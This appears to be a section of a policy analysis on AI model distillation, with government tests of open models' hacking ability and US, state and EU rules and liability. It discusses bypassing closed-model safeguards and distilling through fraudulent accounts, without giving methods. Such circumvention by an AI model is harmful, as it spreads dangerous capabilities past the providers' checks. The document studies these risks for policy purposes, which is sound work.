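Lambert objects that APIs "aren't magically secure". He points out that people keep bypassing the safeguards on closed models, and thinks this spreads dangerous capabilities far faster than fine-tuning a model with more than a trillion parameters. If Anthropic has a truly dangerous capability, he argues, the only coherent response is to keep it off any API that customers can query directly. That is a good reason to keep the most dangerous models off general sale, but not to publish them, since someone with the weights doesn't have to bypass the provider's safeguards. Fine-tuning can also be easier than Lambert's example suggests, since the Qwen model that Jackrong retrained has only 27 billion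 parameters.

The comparison so far has been between two ways of offering the same model, but an API can look worse when the closed model is much stronger than anything competitors would publish. Suppose the best public model scores 50. Publishing a model that scores 60 raises the public level to 60, while selling access to a model that scores 90 raises it to 66 if distillers close 40% of the gap between that model and the best public one. A regulator who examined only the open release would miss the larger increase.

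### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between open and closed models affects how much a closed teacher can add to an open model and how long the closed model's developer can keep a capability to itself. Estimates of the lag differ because they measure different things. Raschka and Epoch AI use general indexes of ability, while Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. The British government's AI Security Institute covers only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, some with unpublished questions.

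| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out; 93 days by 3 December 2026 |
| Raschka | General ability, Amazon Ergo | 175 days when the weights came out |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
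| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The larger lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones flatter open models, perhaps because developers train towards tests they can see.

By any of these measures, a closed model keeps a capability out of public hands for less than a year, even if nobody distills it after release. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare by using the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Alexander similarly regards a six-month lead as a warning period.

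In the earlier illustration, distillation accounted for about a month and a half of Epoch AI's four-month lag. Keeping the strongest closed models closed would then still provide a delay of about two and a half months.

However, distillation may have shortened this lag, because the open models in these estimates may have learned from closed ones before release. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. If he is right, better API defences should lengthen the lag. It is too early to tell whether they have, since Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its strongest protections.

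### Learning from open teachers

A developer can distil from an open-weight model instead of a closed one. Thinking Machines trained the base of its Inkling model independently, but according to Sequoia Capital it began the next stage of training with examples from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation from an open model with a permissive licence as authorised, so a developer can do this without using fake accounts or breaking terms of service.

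An API provider has a stronger defence if the student could have been trained on an open model's outputs instead. If an open model only a few months behind would have taught the student nearly as well, the closed model added little to the danger. This is more plausible given Lambert's observation that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The provider would still have to show that the open model was good at the particular skill the student learned.

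A leak is also hard to contain. Sequoia Capital describes capability passing from American closed models to Chinese open ones, allegedly without permission, and then lawfully into Western models.

Sequoia Capital would rather have closed developers sell training rights directly to verified Western companies. Access would lag behind the newest models, auditors would check how buyers used it, and the most sensitive biological and hacking capabilities could stay off limits. Providers would learn more about who was training on their models' answers. But the firm would let buyers publish the resulting weights, so any dangerous capabilities the safeguards missed would still become permanently public.

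Open teachers affect the case for restriction mainly by making the release of the most capable models more consequential. When a developer publishes such a model, the few people who can retrain it get a new starting point, and everyone working with smaller models gets a new teacher. Withholding it could therefore also slow the improvement of small open models, at least for distillers who can't get answers from a closed model.

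### Kimi K3 and other models that need no further teaching

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that an open model can be harmful before anyone distills a closed model into it, although both arguments usually assume it can't. The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, after Moonshot had launched it but before the planned release of its weights.

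K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the browser test described earlier, beating GLM-5.2, which had been the open-weight model most capable of hacking. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

The institutes also used a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and they estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

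| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable American closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 out of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 out of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

The institutes concluded from the one complete attack that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways, since nobody was defending it and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes called their results preliminary and based their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

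K3 was well behind the American models, but the comparison probably understates how useful it is to a criminal. The institutes measured the American models' full ability by switching off their system-level safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. A criminal can therefore use all of K3's ability, but only as much of a closed model's as its safeguards allow.

Open models have since become more dangerous. A summary on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither completed AISI's hardest network.

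Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, and Anthropic had kept Mythos 5, a June model, off general sale and reported no attempts to distill it. K3.1 Pro, an open model, still matched Mythos 5 on these tests within months. A developer can therefore guard a closed model and still lose its lead, because others can reach the same level another way. This is a stronger argument than distillation against the idea that keeping a model closed contains its capabilities.

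It also casts doubt on the suggestion that distillation explains K3's weakness at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises that possibility too. If K3 did inherit its teacher's limits, Moonshot seems to have overcome much of the problem by the next release. AISI used different tests in December, though, so K3.1 Pro may still struggle with the browser attacks that K3 failed at.

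If a model is dangerous as released, the case for restricting it doesn't depend on what others might later add through distillation. Its developer may have distilled a closed model before release, as the White House alleges of K3 and Anthropic alleges of GLM-5.3, but the developer could have tested the result. Once the weights are public, restrictions are useful only against more capable models.

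### When each case is weaker

Whether distillation weakens either case depends mostly on whether old open models can substitute for new ones and whether distillers can still learn from closed models.

| | Distillers can learn from closed models | Distillers can't learn from closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Old open models do about as well as new ones | Weakens both the case for restricting open weights and the claim that closed models are contained | Weakens only the case for restriction, and only if existing open models are good enough teachers |
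| Old open models fall well behind | Weakens only the claim that closed models are contained | Weakens neither |

Present evidence best fits the lower left of the table, at least for people who need only a few thousand answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues increased their student models' dangerous capabilities by training them on permitted answers. The students still performed well below the best teacher, though the larger student closed more of its gap with that teacher. For a company that needs millions of answers, improved API defences may be shifting the situation towards the lower right.

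The answer may also differ by skill. An old model may catch up at hacking largely through practice, but in chemistry the quality of the starting model and the teacher probably matters more.

The evidence about old models is the weakest here, and it would be fairly cheap to improve. Researchers could train several generations of similarly sized open-weight models on the same answers from a current closed model, then measure how much of the performance gap between them remained. If the oldest model performed nearly as well as the newest after this training, much of the case for restricting new releases of that size would no longer hold.

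## Where laws and official policy have placed the duty

American policy places the duty on foreign distillers. The federal government asks API providers for voluntary help and has encouraged companies to publish open weights. California and the European Union regulate the developers of very large models, both open and closed, but their rules depend mostly on how much computing power a developer used, and making an existing model dangerous by training it on a few thousand answers takes very little.

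### Contracts and criminal law

Distillers who open an account accept the provider's ban on building competing models from its outputs. If they break the ban, the provider can close their account or sue for breach of contract.

These terms protect the provider's business and are poorly suited to preventing dangerous distillation. Someone who trains a private model for hacking may break the provider's rules against misuse without building anything that competes with Claude or GPT. The contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. A person who downloads answers somebody else collected, as Jackrong mostly did, may have made no promise to the provider about those answers. People harmed by the finished model aren't parties either, so they generally couldn't sue under the contract.

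Criminal law can apply to distillers who use fraudulent credentials. CNAS says they may be committing wire fraud and violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models for making fake images of people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, so even a provider with Microsoft's resources has trouble bringing such people to court.

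### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum on distillation, NSTM-4. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the memorandum went to the heads of federal departments and agencies. It therefore directs the government's own work and does not regulate companies.

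According to *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article by a lawyer who favours sanctions on the distillers, the memorandum commits the administration to telling American AI companies about foreign distillation campaigns, helping them coordinate, and working with them on best practices. The administration will also "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. IAPS wants the government to add specific accountability mechanisms, since agreeing to explore measures doesn't commit it to using any.

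The memorandum concerns industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China, so it does not cover an American who trains a model on a thousand collected answers, however dangerous that model is. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, said the distillers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models.

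### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, also called H.R. 8283, would give the government more specific powers. As two members introduced it on 15 April 2026, the bill defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The distiller must also have done at least one of the following:

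- got around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- used fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- broken terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Because breaking the terms is enough to count as an attack, a foreign researcher who paid for the answers under a real name could be treated as an attacker. The bill mainly targets companies linked to China and Russia, but its definition of an "entity of concern" also includes any other foreign person who carries out such an attack. That could include a student in France, but not an American who did the same thing.

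The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and the foreign resellers that help them, and would publish a list of attackers. The president could then freeze any of their assets under U.S. jurisdiction, but wouldn't have to. A government committee would also have to vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named on it. In the bill as introduced, that vote covers only attacks after the first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic has already disclosed would not trigger it. The power to freeze assets, however, covers earlier attacks too.

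Even putting a distiller on the Entity List might not stop an American provider from serving it. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department does not treat API access to a model as subject to its export rules. CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to close this gap.

H.R. 8283 would protect closed American models from unauthorised copying, whether or not the copy is dangerous. It would not cover a hacking model trained on answers from gpt-oss, because anyone can download gpt-oss.

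The Lobby, a website that tracks legislation, records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0, so some of these details may have changed. Just Security notes that Congress may attach the bill to its annual defence legislation. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), a commentary in Brown University's student political magazine, urged the government to pass it.

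### What API providers have to do

No U.S. federal rule appears to require an API provider to verify its customers' identities or defend its models against distillation. H.R. 8283 would set up a confidential channel for providers to voluntarily report attacks and have officials publish best practices, but it would not create such a requirement.

Other federal proposals are voluntary too. A presidential memorandum from June 2026 tells defence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" to protect leading models from copying, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October bill under which NIST, the US standards agency, would write that guidance.

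Sanctions could indirectly require limited identity checks. Just Security expects that if the government put Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, American cloud companies and API resellers would have to screen their customers for links to those laboratories. This would help against Alibaba or Moonshot, but not against an unknown actor who isn't on a list.

The law may also discourage providers from sharing information about distillation. Competitors that exchange information can break antitrust law, and CNAS adds that the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their customers. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. CNAS and Just Security both want similar guidance on distillation. Until that guidance exists, a provider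 has a reasonable excuse for missing a campaign spread across several companies, but less excuse for ignoring suspicious requests on its own API.

### California and New York

Federal policy has encouraged open-weight releases. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* praises open-weight models as valuable to startups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data, and calls for America to lead in them. The binding rules come from the states.

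California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a general-purpose model. The law requires them to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model of that size. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. These duties apply whether the developer publishes the weights or sells access through an API.

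SB 53 counts the computing used for the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning toward its threshold, but no clause adds the computing used to produce a teacher model's answers. If distillation lets a developer reach the same ability with several times less computing, as Epoch AI's measurements weakly suggest, a distilled model is more likely to fall below the threshold than an equally capable model trained without a teacher. The law also doesn't cover an outsider who retrains a released model, unless that person's own computing reaches the threshold.

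SB 53 also leaves unclear whether a closed model's developer should plan for harm from smaller models retrained on that model's outputs. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by what a very large model does in an incident, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. If a small retrained model gives that help, the large model plays no direct part in the incident. The law's security provisions concern the theft of unreleased weights, which distillation doesn't require.

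The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly. It generally covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, but the threshold for a model made by distilling one of those was only $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The June wording therefore indicates what legislators had in mind, but may not match what developers will have to do. Even that wording would not have covered a hobbyist such as Jackrong, who paid for the training personally.

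### The European Union's test for modified models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its developer. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce serious risks from their use. Publishing the weights under a free licence exempts a developer from some documentation requirements, but not from these heavier duties. The Act doesn't specifically require identity checks or defences against distillation, although a provider might need both to meet its duty to reduce serious risks.

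Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 help decide whether someone who modifies a released model becomes the provider of a new one. As a rule of thumb, they do if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Their duties then cover only what they changed.

Small distillation projects fall far below this threshold. Each token takes roughly the same computing to train on in fine-tuning as in the original training, so a third of the computing means roughly a third of the tokens. For a model originally trained on 18 trillion tokens, that is about 6 trillion more. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens, or one 600,000th of that amount. Even Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total only about 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at the average length implied by the February estimates that CNAS cites.

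The Commission chose the threshold to identify changes that significantly affect a model's capabilities or risks. It suits distillation poorly because much of the added danger depends on the choice of teacher model, as the chemistry experiment showed. A third party could make a model much more dangerous without becoming its provider, while the releaser would remain the provider of only the original model.

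The EU AI Act is better suited to distillation that happens before a model is released, because the developer is then the provider of the finished model. The Act's preamble also counts computing spent on generating synthetic data towards the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and this arguably includes the computing a teacher model used to write its answers.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

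A company's safety framework could cover risks that legislators left out, and California requires the largest developers to follow theirs. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets thresholds for what its own models can do in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks from that period took a similar approach. None of the three had a separate threshold for how dangerous another developer's model could become by training on the company's outputs. They also required companies to protect model weights from theft, but that does not stop distillation.

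OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic reserved a similar option in its 2024 policy, since revised, because it reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

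This is marginal-risk reasoning, and distillation makes it circular. If a closed model's answers help somebody build a dangerous open model, the closed model's developer could then cite the open model as a reason to weaken its own safeguards. A framework could prevent this by requiring the developer to check whether the open model had learned from the closed model's outputs, but the dispute over Kimi K3 shows that this can be hard to establish.

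### The debate over banning open models

In July 2026 Lambert argued that policymakers were conflating Chinese companies' distillation of American models with the separate problem of what to do when an open-weight model became as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He thought the two together were building support for banning or indefinitely delaying any open model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. He expected such a model within six months.

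Lambert calls the campaign against distillation largely regulatory capture, because Anthropic would gain if the government banned the companies it accuses. Amodei denies wanting a ban on open models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the American measures as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

Lambert is right that a model's origin and its danger are separate questions. But they are connected when a third party uses distillation to make a harmless open model dangerous. A government would miss this risk if it tested open models only as released, or if it punished only the use of fake accounts.

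The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, has said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual-property theft. Axios reports that supporters of open models warn that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open-weight models, including independently built ones.

H.R. 8283 gives this worry some basis. Officials could infer that somebody was extracting a model's capabilities based on the volume of requests, the coordinated use of several accounts, or activity that coincided with the development of another model. A foreign company whose engineers used Claude to write ordinary software while they built their own model might show all these signs. The bill wouldn't treat this use alone as an attack, but the company could struggle to prove what it had done with Claude's answers.

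The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that unnamed experts want to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, because terms of service vary between companies and can change often. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research. These changes would protect honest developers, but requiring fraud would also excuse a distiller who paid under a real name and built something dangerous.

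Sanctions could make open models hard to use even without a ban. Just Security concedes that freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on its weights. It recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption.

Congress has also considered a bill to compete with Chinese open models by promoting American open-source models and publicising the risks of using Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The bill would leave the choice of model to users.

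### If a stranger's distilled model causes harm

Suppose an American buys 5,000 answers from a closed model under their own name. They train a lawfully released open model on those answers and use the result to shut down a hospital's computers. The attacker is criminally liable, and the hospital could sue for its losses. The API provider could probably sue for breach of contract. But H.R. 8283 would not apply even if Congress had passed it, because the distiller is American.

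The law is less clear if the American only publishes the retrained model and somebody else attacks the hospital. None of the California or EU rules described above would require a small distiller to test the model before publishing it. The hospital would have to argue that releasing it untested was negligent or reckless, and that the attacker's crime does not excuse the publisher.

| Party | Possible liability | What the law leaves open |
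|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Criminal charges; a lawsuit by the hospital | Little, if anyone can identify the attacker |
| Distiller, if a different person | A negligence claim; breach of the provider's terms | Whether a small distiller must test a model before publishing it |
| Releaser | A negligence claim; penalties if it broke its duties under SB 53 or the AI Act | Whether it should have allowed for teachers that did not yet exist |
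| API provider | A negligence claim; penalties if it broke its duties under SB 53 or the AI Act | Whether it had to check the customer or notice what the answers could teach together |
| Cloud company or routing service | A negligence claim, probably a difficult one | Whether it had to share records that would have exposed the distiller |

Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, and the fines, up to $1 million per violation, would not compensate the hospital. A company could also obey every reporting rule and still have contributed to the attack.

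European law may soon help some victims, though more often injured people than hospitals. A revised EU directive treats software as a product and is due to cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as a manufacturer. But it exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gave the weights away might not be liable.

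To win against either company, the hospital would have to persuade a court that ordinary care required more than the written rules did. Voluntary guidance could help, because courts often consider accepted practice when they decide what was reasonable. If NIST advised API providers to verify certain customers, a provider that ignored the advice would have a harder time defending its conduct, even though no law required the check.
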